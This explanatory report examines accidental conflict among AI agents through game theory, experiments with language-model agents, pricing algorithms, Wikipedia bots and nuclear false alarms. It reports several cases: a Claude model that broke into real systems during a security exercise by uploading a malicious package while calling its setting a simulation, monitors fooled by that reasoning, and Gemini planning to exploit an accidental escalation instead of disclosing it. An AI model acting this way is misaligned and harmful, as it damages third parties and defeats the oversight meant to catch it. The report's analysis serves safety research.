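The remaining safeguards are simple limits on what agents may do after a breach. A delay gives an agent time to check the record or ask a person before it retaliates, which lowers $r$. (Slow communication is different, because it leaves agents acting on old information.) The cost is that a deliberate defector can exploit its partner throughout the delay. If grim trigger waits $d$ extra rounds and nobody errs, it deters defection only when

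$$\delta^{\,d+1} \ge \frac{1}{2}.$$

The agent can wait at most five extra rounds at δ = 0.9, but nearly 700 at δ = 0.999. At the higher value, agents that meet every second could pause for more than ten minutes.

Reversible actions reduce the harm from each error. In the earlier example of a hundred agents, the chance of at least one irreversible accident was about 30% in the first year. If the owners can undo any action for a day and notice 95% of the dangerous slips in that time, the chance falls to 1.8%. But they have to store old versions, and no partner can rely on a result until that day has passed. An agent allowed to reverse its partner's actions on its own can also do new damage if it has misread them.

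A cap on retaliation limits $L$. Suppose both agents defect for a fixed number of rounds after any defection and then start again.

| Rounds of punishment | Smallest δ that deters defection without errors | Share of time in punishment at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | none below 1 | 2% |
| **2** | 0.62 | 4% |
| **3** | 0.54 | 6% |
| **10** | 0.50 | 17% |

Capping retaliation at two or three rounds avoids most of the accidental conflict and weakens deterrence only a little. A single round of retaliation, as in win-stay, lose-shift, is too short to deter defection.

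Where agents can overuse a resource by any amount, the size of the response needs a cap too. Suppose taking $x$ too much raises an agent's payoff by $2x$ and lowers its partner's by $3x$, and each agent answers an offence with one $m$ times as large. For patient agents, deterrence requires $3m\ge2$, so $m$ must be at least 2/3. If $m$ is below 1, the retaliation dies out after total overuse of $1/(1-m)$ times the original slip. If $m$ is above 1, each response is larger than the last. When agents try to match each offence exactly, overestimating each other's overuse by 10% is enough to make them escalate. With $m=0.8$, retaliation still dies out if they overestimate by less than 25%. However, even with accurate estimates, total overuse is five times the original slip, and underestimating by more than about 17% would make deliberate overuse worthwhile.

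## Testing the predictions on language-model agents

The calculations so far start from a known strategy, such as tit-for-tat or grim trigger, but a language model's strategy isn't known in advance. To find out whether the theory describes such agents, researchers have to let them play, add errors and measure how often cooperation recovers.

### What a good test needs

A test should record both what each agent meant to do and what it did. This is easy when the experimenters' software causes the errors by changing actions after the agent has chosen them, but much harder when the agent makes the errors itself.

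The test should also compare several error rates, because much of the theory concerns how cooperation changes with ε. A lower error rate, for example, makes generous tit-for-tat agents cooperate more but doesn't raise long-run cooperation between ordinary tit-for-tat agents. Low cooperation at a single error rate could mean that the agents repair disputes badly, or just that they err very often.

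Realistic stakes matter too, because a model that recognises a textbook game may play the textbook strategy. None of the experiments below has realistic stakes, since they all use points or invented crises.

Finally, a test needs enough runs. If an outcome occurs in a third of runs, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points with 20 runs, 9 with 100, and 4 with 500.

### Strategies written by language models

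In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The models described each strategy in words, and ChatGPT-4o turned the descriptions into Python programs. Each model produced 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each style of prompt. The programs then played matches of 1,000 rounds. In the noisy matches, the software reversed each action with a 10% probability, so the intended action is always known.

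The default prompt explained the game directly. A second version, "Refine", had the model criticise its strategy and rewrite it. A third, "Prose", described a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, without the language of game theory. The models seem to have recognised the game anyway and wrote game-theoretic strategies.

The table gives the average payoff per round when two cooperative programs by the same model met.

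| Prompt | ChatGPT-4o, no errors | ChatGPT-4o, 10% errors | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no errors | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Default** | 3.00 | 2.62 | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| **Refine** | 2.99 | 2.61 | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| **Prose** | 2.82 | 2.74 | 2.64 | 2.51 |

According to Willis and colleagues, most cooperative and neutral programs opened with cooperation and then roughly followed tit-for-tat. In a long match with errors, two tit-for-tat agents average 2.25. At a 10% error rate, two generous tit-for-tat agents average 2.74, and two agents that always mean to cooperate average 2.89. ChatGPT-4o's programs are therefore closer to the generous version. Claude's default programs averaged 2.07, which is worse than ordinary tit-for-tat. With these payoffs, two agents that cooperate in a share $c$ of rounds average at least $1+2c$, so Claude's default programs cooperated at most 54%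 of the time.

Claude's programs recovered from errors much better when the prompt described a real-world situation. Wording also made a large difference with the persona formats discussed earlier.

Willis and colleagues then let the attitudes compete in populations of 12. At each step, they picked one agent with a probability proportional to its total payoff and replaced a randomly chosen agent with a copy of it. They repeated this until all 12 agents had the same attitude. If every attitude earned the same payoff, each would take over with a probability equal to its starting share, so we need to compare takeover rates with starting shares.

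Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition instead of 100. Populations began either balanced, with four agents of each attitude, or with eight aggressive agents and two of each other attitude. The table shows how often aggressive agents took over. The last row, calculated for this report, is the average over all four models and three prompts.

| Default prompt | Balanced, no errors | Balanced, 10% errors | Aggressive majority, no errors | Aggressive majority, 10% errors |
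|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting share** | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| **Average over all prompts** | 12.9% | 28.8% | 41.8% | 64.5% |

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, errors raised the rate of aggressive takeovers from 2% to 24% in balanced populations and from 12% to 60% in populations with an aggressive majority. Both of the higher rates are still somewhat below the aggressive agents' starting shares of 33% and 67%, which are the takeover rates that chance alone would produce. Errors therefore removed most of the disadvantage of being aggressive but did not make it an advantage.

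Gemini 2.5 Flash is the main exception. With the Prose prompt, its aggressive agents took over 40% of balanced populations and 77% of those with an aggressive majority. With the Refine prompt, they took over 73% of the aggressive-majority populations. The study's results table also shows Gemini 3.1 Pro at 70% with the Prose prompt, but the text doesn't list this as exceeding the starting share. With 500 runs, 70% could easily be due to chance.

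In Willis and colleagues' tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's default programs, errors seem to have narrowed the aggressive programs' disadvantage by lowering the other programs' payoffs. Aggressive programs were in conflict most of the time even without errors, while cooperative programs lost nearly a third of their payoff against each other when errors were added. Averaged over opponents of all three attitudes, aggressive programs earned 60% as much as cooperative programs without errors and 80% as much with them. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors help aggressive agents by masking deliberate defection, but aggressive programs gained almost nothing against cooperative ones, averaging 1.42 without errors and 1.45 with them.

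This also suggests that population size matters. When errors occurred, Claude's aggressive default programs earned less than the others against every attitude. Luck often outweighs such a difference in a population of 12, but in a population of a thousand, aggression should almost never take over from the same starting shares.

Both studies used only one error rate, and it was high. The runs are also not fully independent, because each set of 500 reused the same 75 programs. The margin of 4 points therefore covers chance in the selection process but not how much results would differ with another batch of programs, so Zúñiga Bolívar limits the conclusions to the programs tested. The noisy matches used separate programs written for a game with errors, so the comparison is between two sets of strategies as well as two error rates.

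It isn't clear whether errors affect newer models less. Errors reduced cooperative takeovers by an average of 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Zúñiga Bolívar calculates that a gap this large could well be due to chance. GPT-5.4 Mini had the largest single drop, from 70% to 42% with the Refine prompt.

### What makes models slow to forgive

The length of a dispute usually affects the amount of conflict more than the error rate does. Several experiments are relevant to dispute length because they change what agents remember, how fast they communicate or what they know about each other. None of them adds random errors, so they show how models respond to deliberate defections.

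In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open-weight models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. Agents could see between 0 and 80 past rounds. As the visible history grew, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The declines varied widely in size. In a game of trust, Mistral-7B's cooperation rate fell from 38% with two visible rounds to 35% with 80, while Gemma-3-12B's fell from 51% to under 10%.

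The Prisoner's Dilemma results are milder. Five of the seven models cooperated in nearly every round when they could see at least one past round. As the number of visible rounds rose from two to 80, Mistral-7B's cooperation rate fell from 97% to 85% and GPT-OSS-20B's from 92% to 21%.

Liu and colleagues tested whether long prompts were reducing cooperation in the trust game by keeping 80 rounds visible but replacing 78 of them with invented mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so the record of past defections had caused most of the decline. Written reasoning could reduce cooperation further. In the game where reasoning had the largest effect, Llama-3.3-70B with 80 visible rounds cooperated 100% of the time when it gave only its decision and 6.9% when it reasoned first.

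The number of past rounds an agent sees could affect how often accidental conflict occurs. Suppose a partner always means to cooperate but slips in 1% of rounds. An agent that sees the last two rounds will find a defection about 2% of the time, while one that sees the last 80 will find one 55% of the time. If any visible defection makes the agent less willing to cooperate, a single slip will reduce its willingness for 80 rounds instead of two.

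In the earlier stag hunt calculation, longer memory instead protected joint effort, because the agents averaged over all the rounds they remembered. So the harm from memory probably depends on whether an agent weighs a defection against all the cooperation around it. Liu and colleagues give some evidence that training can change this. After they trained Mistral-7B on reasoning about long-term benefits, taken from a different game, its cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with 80 visible rounds rose from 85% to 100%, though each setting had only three runs.

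Communication delays weaken cooperation for a different reason. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had two copies of GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4 play a Prisoner's Dilemma for 60 seconds, choosing an action every second. The agents knew that a change of action took up to 20 seconds to take effect and reach the partner. Mutual cooperation fell at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, then partly recovered at 15 and 20.

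Theory predicts the fall, because punishment that comes later deters less. One agent took its partner's slow response for patience and chose to defect. Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the recovery to slower cycles of retaliation, but the length of the game may explain much of it. With a 20-second delay, the partner's response to a defection takes effect after 40 seconds at the earliest, which leaves too little time for many rounds of retaliation. The study ran only ten trials per delay and gave every agent the same agreeable, careless and anxious personality.

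Agents may also stop cooperating because they know they can't see everything. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou tested this in a stag hunt with four players, each a different model. Everyone got 10 if all four hunted the stag. Otherwise, those who hunted hare got 3 and those who hunted the stag got nothing. Before acting, each agent sent one word. In the "ring", each agent saw only its two neighbours' words. In the "star", one agent saw every word and the others saw only that agent's word.

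| Rounds in which all four joined | Everyone sees all messages | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt describes who sees what** | 70% | 5% | 0% |
| **Prompt doesn't mention it** | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The agents received the same messages in both rows, so missing information can't explain the collapse. El Mir and colleagues suggest that agents became suspicious of players whose messages they couldn't see. The stag hunt is sensitive to such doubts because joining has the higher expected payoff only if $10p^3 > 3$, where $p$ is the probability that each other player joins. This requires $p$ to be above about 67%.

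However, the prompts in the second row also left out the number of players. Cooperation differed by 30 points even when everyone saw every message, so knowledge of restrictions can't fully explain the difference. A cleaner test would state the number of players in both prompts.

In another condition, one agent always promised to hunt the stag and then hunted hare. The others' cooperation fell from 98% in the first round to 43% in the second. Mixtral and DeepSeek agents gave up on the stag for the rest of the game in every trial, while most Qwen and Llama agents kept trying at least occasionally. Because the group could never succeed, giving up was the better response, so this result doesn't show how the models would respond to a single slip.

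A version in which the betrayer kept its promise half the time comes closer. The others' cooperation declined more gradually, from 97% to 48% over five rounds. Joining would still have been better than playing safe if the other two honest agents had each joined more than about 77% of the time, but the average had fallen to 62% by the second round. As in the quantal response calculation, doubts about the others were enough to make playing safe the better choice.

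A model's willingness to forgive may not carry over from one setting to another. GPT-4o gave up permanently in all 27 of its trials with four players, but in only 10 of 27 with five or six. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) found that Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving of three companies' models when it chose each move itself. Yet the programs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for Willis and colleagues recovered worst from errors. Claude 3 Haiku is an older and smaller model, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they are a good reason not to assume that a company's models are all equally forgiving.

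Large groups can fail to cooperate even when agents make no errors. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write selfish and public-spirited strategies for three group dilemmas. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever was earning more. When the users' agents played in larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and everyone did badly.

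The incentives make this unsurprising. In the public goods game, a contributor gives up 1 and gets back $2/n$ in a group of $n$, a net loss of 0.5 in a group of 4 and 0.97 in a group of 64. Each agent also saw only how many others had cooperated, the kind of record that supports the least cooperation in large groups. If a deployment like this fails, mistakes may not be the cause.

### Accidents in a simulated nuclear crisis

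*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) added accidents to simulated crises between nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led the rival powers in 21 games. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and chose an action at the same time, from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each action had a score that the models couldn't see. Announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration scored 125, a limited nuclear strike 450 and all-out nuclear war 1,000.

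Any action scoring 125 or more had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of being raised one to three steps by the software, depending on whether the risk of miscalculation had been assessed as low, medium or high. The affected model was told that the escalation was an accident, but its opponent was shown only the action. Accidents occurred 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. They affected about 7% of all actions, a total that includes actions too mild to trigger an accident.

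Models reached all-out nuclear war (1,000) three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two were accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning (950) in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes (725) in the other, and the software raised both to 1,000. Both accidents came on the last turn, so neither side could explain or respond.

No model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts suggested considering this. Some wrote about exploiting the confusion instead. After one accident, Gemini wrote that its opponent probably now overestimated its willingness to take risks, and that it would take advantage of this. Messages helped agents return to cooperation in the communication experiment described earlier, but they can't clear up accidents that agents choose not to disclose.

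Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne compares this to people's tendency to attribute what others do to their character and overlook their circumstances. But assuming intent was reasonable. Models went well beyond what they had announced in 10% to 24% of turns, depending on the model, or roughly 105 times in all. Even if all 46 accidents were among these actions, most of them were intentional. An honest explanation might therefore have achieved little unless the opponent could verify it.

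One published criticism of the simulation is that its accidents only made actions more violent. Real failures can also cancel or delay an order. In theory, the direction of errors matters. If mistakes can turn cooperation into defection but never the reverse, two tit-for-tat agents end up defecting forever instead of cooperating half the time.

Another objection in the same criticism is that the study counts accidents as the models' own choices. This is partly right. Payne states clearly in the main text that GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. But the table of nuclear thresholds lists GPT-5.2 as reaching all-out war in 14% of games and Claude in 0%, and Payne writes in four footnotes that GPT-5.2 "chose" it. Without the accidents, the figure would be 0% for both models.

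The simulation also doesn't measure accidental conflict in the sense used here. The two powers start in a dispute, and the side that takes the more violent action gains territory. Accidents become possible only after a model has raised the prospect of using nuclear weapons, so they can worsen a deliberate conflict but can't start one. The simulation is therefore much better evidence about how models interpret an unexplained escalation than about how often errors lead to war.

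### The experiment that is still missing

None of these studies compares several rates of slips. Payne's simulation has three accident rates, but they depend on how risky the situation seemed. If games with more accidents had gone worse, the cause could have been either the accidents or the situation.

The results so far broadly fit the theory. Errors sharply reduced the earnings of cooperative programs that had cooperated almost perfectly without errors. Delayed punishment deterred less, and doubts about a partner were enough to end joint effort in the stag hunt. But many different strategies would produce the same pattern. The theory's predictions about how cooperation changes with the error rate are sharper. The table shows the expected cooperation rate over a match of 1,000 rounds between two agents with the same strategy, starting from cooperation.

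| Strategy | ε = 0.1% | ε = 1% | ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 43% | 6% | 10% |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 72% | 52% | 50% |
| **Generous tit-for-tat (g = 1/3)** | 99.7% | 97% | 79% |

(Grim trigger does slightly better at 10% than at 1% because agents that mean to defect cooperate by mistake more often.)

An error rate of 1% separates the three strategies best, and it's closer to the rate owners hope for than the 10% that researchers have used. This test would cost almost nothing with strategies written as programs, because researchers could rerun the matches with the same programs at each error rate without querying a model again.

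Testing models that choose every move themselves would cost more, but not much. Thirty games of 500 rounds at each of four error rates would require 120,000 decisions. At the prices Han and colleagues paid in their payoff-scaling experiments, those decisions would cost about $11 for GPT-5.4 Nano and $200 for Grok 4.20, though longer histories would raise the cost.

Another useful test would be to misreport some actions to the partner without changing the actions themselves. In these studies, researchers only added errors that changed actions. Theory predicts that misreadings do far more damage than slips to agents that keep track of who was at fault, but little extra damage to generous agents. If agents start long feuds after a few false reports but recover quickly from real slips, their owners should spend more on a reliable shared log than on making the agents more accurate.

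## Checking the estimate against records of deployed systems

Records of deployed systems show how agents behave when they do real work for their owners, but hardly anyone kept those records to measure accidental conflict, and they are easy to misread.

Records usually contain a count of incidents, which combines the effects of the error rate, the chance of retaliation and the length of disputes. To turn the count into a rate, an analyst needs the number of interactions in which an incident could have happened. The records should also be detailed enough to show whether the first breach was a mistake. The deployed system has to resemble the planned one, above all in whether the owners compete, whether the agents can retaliate and whether a person can step in.

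### Wikipedia's editing bots

Volunteers run thousands of small programs, called bots, that maintain Wikipedia's articles. Wikipedia logs every edit, so researchers can count how often one bot reverts another, which means restoring the page to its state before the other bot's edit.

In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) examined reverts between bots in 13 language editions of Wikipedia over its first ten years. On English Wikipedia, each bot reverted other bots 105 times on average. The study described these exchanges as "fights" that sometimes continued for years. But bots edit far more than people do, and a table in the study's supporting material gives a different impression.

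| English Wikipedia, 2001–2010 | Bots reverting bots | People reverting people |
|---|---|---|
| **Reverts per editor** | 105 | 3 |
| **Reverts as a share of edits** | 0.2% | 7.9% |
| **Pairs with at least one revert in each direction** | 46% | 9% |

Per edit, people reverted each other roughly 40 times as often as bots did. The apparent retaliation in the last row may not be real, because the row pools all pages. Two bots count as a pair that reverted each other even if each undid only one of the other's edits, on different articles and months apart.

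Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, collected the 561,936 cases of one bot reverting another on articles in seven Wikipedia editions up to 2016. In 94% of cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on the same article. Only 1.5% of the reverts belonged to exchanges of more than two reverts. The median revert came 62 days after the edit it undid, which is slower than we would expect if the bots were fighting.

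They then used edit summaries, discussions and approval requests to find out what the bots were doing. About 96% of the reverts came from maintaining links between language editions and redirects from alternative titles. For example, when an editor renames an article, a bot updates the redirects to point to the new title. If somebody later restores the old name, a second bot points them back. The second bot has "reverted" the first, although both are doing the same job and may run the same code. The largest apparent conflict involved Addbot, which undid 146,614 edits by other bots in 20 days in March 2013. It was deleting links that a new central database had made redundant, and Wikipedia's editors had approved the task in advance.

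Geiger and Halfaker concluded that at most 4% of these reverts were real conflict, and probably about 0.5%. A plain count of reverts therefore overstates conflict by a factor of at least 25 and perhaps 200. Reverts between bots made up 0.5% to 1% of bots' article edits, so the 0.5% estimate gives one conflicting revert in 20,000 to 40,000 edits, and the 4% limit gives at most one in 2,500.

Disputes started even less often than that, because one fault can produce hundreds of reverts. In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references that it was supposed to repair. AnomieBOT, another developer's bot, restored them, and CyberBot II deleted them again. The bots reverted each other 396 times, including 41 times in four days on a single article. After several editors complained, CyberBot II's developer switched it off and fixed the bug.

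Mathbot and FrescoBot also exchanged 41 reverts, but over two and a half years. Mathbot wrote certain links in a long form, and FrescoBot shortened them whenever it ran, which was every month or two. The developers had no real disagreement about the links, but it took that long for anybody to notice. Neither pair of bots had a rule for backing down, so in both cases the length of the dispute, $L$ in the conflict formula, was the time until a person intervened. The slow dispute did less damage per day but lasted more than 200 times as long.

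Some disputes were deliberate. Mathbot's developer considered its links to redirect pages useful, but other developers' bots kept "correcting" them. Editors debated the issue for two months and wrote 17,500 words before settling it. This dispute would be hard to distinguish from an accidental one using the edit log alone.

Wikipedia's bots probably conflict less than competing firms' agents would. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor*, Taha Yasseri, who worked on the first study, points out that the bots follow the same rules and share the goal of improving the encyclopedia. A committee also has to approve each bot's task, and any administrator can block a malfunctioning bot. The bots don't punish one another, so the record provides little evidence of how often strategic agents would retaliate.

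### Pricing algorithms

Sellers' pricing programs resemble the shared server case more closely, because their owners compete and the programs interact repeatedly. Sellers cooperate by keeping prices high and defect by cutting them. Customers pay those higher prices, so a regulator would welcome the breakdown in cooperation that the owners fear. A strategy that quickly repairs accidental disputes could also make a cartel last longer.

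Some field evidence suggests that such cooperation occurs. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that margins at German petrol stations rose by 28% in local markets with two sellers after both adopted pricing software. Margins didn't change in local monopolies, which suggests that the software weakened competition rather than simply setting better prices. But average margins can't show how often price wars broke out or how they ended.

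In the simulations in Ye (2025), *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, two programs learned by trial and error to price the same product while demand switched at random between high and low. Patient programs most often settled on one constant price well above the competitive level. Ye then forced one of them to undercut the other. Prices fell quickly, often to the competitive level, stayed low for a long time and then jumped back to their earlier level. This pattern resembles the capped retaliation described earlier. The smallest possible cut was profitable in only 17% of cases when demand was low and 31% when it was high.

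Recovery was much worse when the programs had different information. Moderately patient programs that could both observe demand learned to charge less during booms, when cheating is most tempting. When only one could observe demand, the other treated these lower prices as cheating and started price wars, until prices were low in both booms and slumps. The firms in Green and Porter's model have a similar problem.

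The best test so far for language models is in Tran and Yu's *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026). They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared its rival's later prices with those in the original. The rival can't distinguish a forced cut from an execution error, so the comparison directly measures retaliation against mistakes.

Programs that had learned by trial and error retaliated against a price cut by lowering their own price 1.3 times as much. Language models that Tran and Yu prompted but did not train rarely retaliated. Among the nine models, the exception was GPT-5.2, which matched a 10% cut in full but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

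Tran and Yu also trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against two kinds of scripted rival and then paired each trained version with a copy of itself.

| Trained against | Profit relative to competition | Response to a forced 10% cut |
|---|---|---|
| **A rival that copies its last price** | 1.50 times | none |
| **A rival that often undercuts it** | 1.49 times | matches it in full |

Both pairs charged about twice their cost in nearly every period, so their price records would look the same, but they would respond quite differently to an error. The first pair would carry on as before. The second pair had learned a form of tit-for-tat and recovered slowly, as the theory predicts. Eight periods after the forced price cut, 77% of the cut remained. In two of the nine training runs against the undercutting rival, the copies started a price war on their own.

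An owner therefore can't conclude from a peaceful record that agents would ignore a mistake. They may simply not have made one yet.

What the agents write is also a poor guide to how they act. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and other models did so in up to 16%, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Fish and colleagues in which prices rose when the experimenters added worries about price wars to the agents' plans. This suggests that agents avoid cutting prices partly because they fear retaliation. Both findings can hold, since an agent can fear a price war that its rival would never start.

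Patience affected prices roughly as the theory predicts. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), patient agents built on GPT-5-mini charged 57% more than the competitive price, and patient DeepSeek-R1 agents charged 22% more. GPT-5-mini agents that gave no weight to the future charged 29% less than the competitive price.

### Trading systems

The best-known accident among competing programs is the "flash crash" of 2010. According to SIPRI, escalating interactions between high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash, in which the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) notes that the market recovered quickly, but that nobody could reverse the damage from a "flash war" between automated weapons.

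Agents that act once a millisecond would get through 900,000 rounds in fifteen minutes. Relying on a person to notice the problem was enough on Wikipedia, but it would be too slow here, so the pause has to be automatic.

One crash isn't enough to estimate a rate, and it may not be accidental conflict in the sense used here. When programs sell because others are selling, the process is closer to the spread of safe play in the stag hunt, since no program is punishing another for a breach.

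Tran and Yu's trading experiments suggest that retaliation is difficult when traders can't see each other's orders. In their simulated market, several informed traders profit most if all of them hold back, but random orders from outsiders partly hide what each one does. Qwen3-8B agents instructed to punish overtrading did so when they could see each other's orders. When they saw only the total, they raised false alarms, and their response to real overtrading was too small to distinguish from zero. Trial-and-error learners did trade with restraint, but this was because noise had made aggressive orders look bad during training and they had stopped trying them, not because of the threat of punishment. A market may therefore be calm because of how its agents happened to be trained, and that calm may not last when the software is updated.

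### Agents that mistook the real world for a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a configuration mistake.

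The measured frequency of such incidents depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. After finding a fourth in a set that this search had missed, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe, which puts the rate at four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million. Neither figure is the chance that a model attacks a real system when a security exercise has been accidentally connected to the internet, because most of the transcripts did not involve that situation.

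Anthropic's attempt to recreate the situation is more informative. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. For two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the figure was about 30%. The incidents were rare because the misconfiguration was rare, but harmful behaviour was common once it occurred, which an average error rate would hide.

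It is also unclear how far these incidents were mistakes. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described them as closer to operational failures, in which the models seemed to believe their targets were part of the simulation. The company later withdrew this explanation, mainly because of Claude Mythos 5. That model had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. One of the systems that installed the package leaked a password, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

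Throughout the incident, Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation, and it clearly stated that the evidence came from real systems for about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. Anthropic also reran the moment just before the model committed to the upload, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that possibility more often, rising from about 11% to 88% of runs, but it went ahead with the upload about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original attack.

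So the model misread its situation in a way that suited its task, and seems to have given too little weight to whether it was right. Claude Opus 4.7 instead recognised that its target was a real company, but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional company's name. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realised that its targets were real, but carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns.

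These cases are a problem for any scheme that forgives an agent whose log proves a mistake. Mythos 5's log would show that it concluded it was in a simulation, planned accordingly and acted as planned, which is the pattern of an innocent perception error. Anthropic found that one set of its monitors would have missed the incident because they accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A safer log would record the evidence an agent received as well as what it concluded.

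None of the four incidents turned into a conflict between agents. Fifteen outside systems installed the malicious package, and Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. PyPI removed the package within an hour, and no one retaliated. The incidents are therefore evidence about the first error only. A victim whose agent was allowed to counter-attack would have seen a deliberate break-in and might well have treated it as one.

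### Accidental nuclear war

The reverse mistake happened on 9 November 1979 at NORAD, the North American air defence command, when an operator loaded a tape of a simulated nuclear attack into the live warning system. *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010) describes this and an alarm in October 1960, when a radar in Greenland picked up an echo from the Moon and the system reported an attack with 99.9% certainty.

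*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) says that no known war has begun by accident. It distinguishes accidental escalation, in which a state does something it didn't intend, from inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts deliberately without knowing that it is crossing an adversary's red line. Accidental escalation is an execution error. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* uses "inadvertent" for a war that begins when one side misreads an event, such as a training exercise or a malfunction. This misreading is a perception error, and the estimates below concern wars that begin this way.

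With no wars to count, researchers have to build the rate from its parts. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, start with how often warning systems produce false alarms. They then follow each alarm through the checks it must pass before leaders would launch missiles. In simplified form, the expected number of launches per year is

$$a\,\big[h\,p_{\text{high}}+(1-h)\,p_{\text{low}}\big],$$

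where $a$ is the number of false alarms per year, $h$ is the share of time when tension is high, and $p_{\text{high}}$ and $p_{\text{low}}$ are the chances that an alarm leads to a launch when tension is high or low. Baum explains in an article for IEET that leaders are more likely to take an alarm for a real attack during a crisis. If that made a launch 100 times as likely, crises that took up only 1% of the time would account for about half the total risk.

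Barrett and colleagues' median estimate for the United States and Russia is about 0.9% per year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%, a 350-fold spread within a single study. *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* gives 1,152 false alarms for 1977 to 1984, or 144 per year, which can help show what that range implies.

| Annual probability | Share of alarms that would lead to war | Chance of at least one war in 50 years |
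|---|---|---|
| **0.02%** | 1 in 720,000 | 1% |
| **0.9%** | 1 in 16,000 | 36% |
| **7%** | about 1 in 2,000 | 97% |

The warning systems and launch procedures in the model date from about 1975. The fifty years since then without an accidental war are evidence against the highest figure, because the $3/m$ rule used earlier for error-free trials gives an upper bound of about 6% per year. But they hardly help distinguish the other two figures. Counting alarms instead of years gives the same bound. At 144 alarms per year there would have been 7,200, so the upper bound is one war per 2,400 alarms, or about 6% per year.

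Researchers have to rely largely on judgement to estimate the chance that an alarm leads to war. Even the alarm counts are poor. Vice reports between 43 and 255 false alarms a year from 1977 to 1983, most of them still classified. Barrett and colleagues note in a supplement that little public data exists for either country.

Published estimates also differ because they measure different things. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, lists 14 ways a nuclear war could begin, only some of which involve false alarms. Vice also cites Martin Hellman's calculation that a person's lifetime risk of dying in a nuclear war is slightly lower than the 1 in 7 risk of dying of cancer. Spread over 80 years, a risk of 1 in 7 is about 0.2% per year. Hellman estimated the risk of dying in a nuclear war rather than the risk of one starting, so his figure can't be compared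 directly with the 0.9%.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that the Cold War's count of zero accidental wars reflects successful de-escalation, not low risk. If so, the record depends on the people who handled the alarms. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported several American missiles, and the man on duty judged the report false and ignored it, although the protocol was to treat it as a real attack. If an automated system followed the protocol, the same number of false alarms could be far more likely to lead to war, and we could not estimate that likelihood from fifty years of human decisions.
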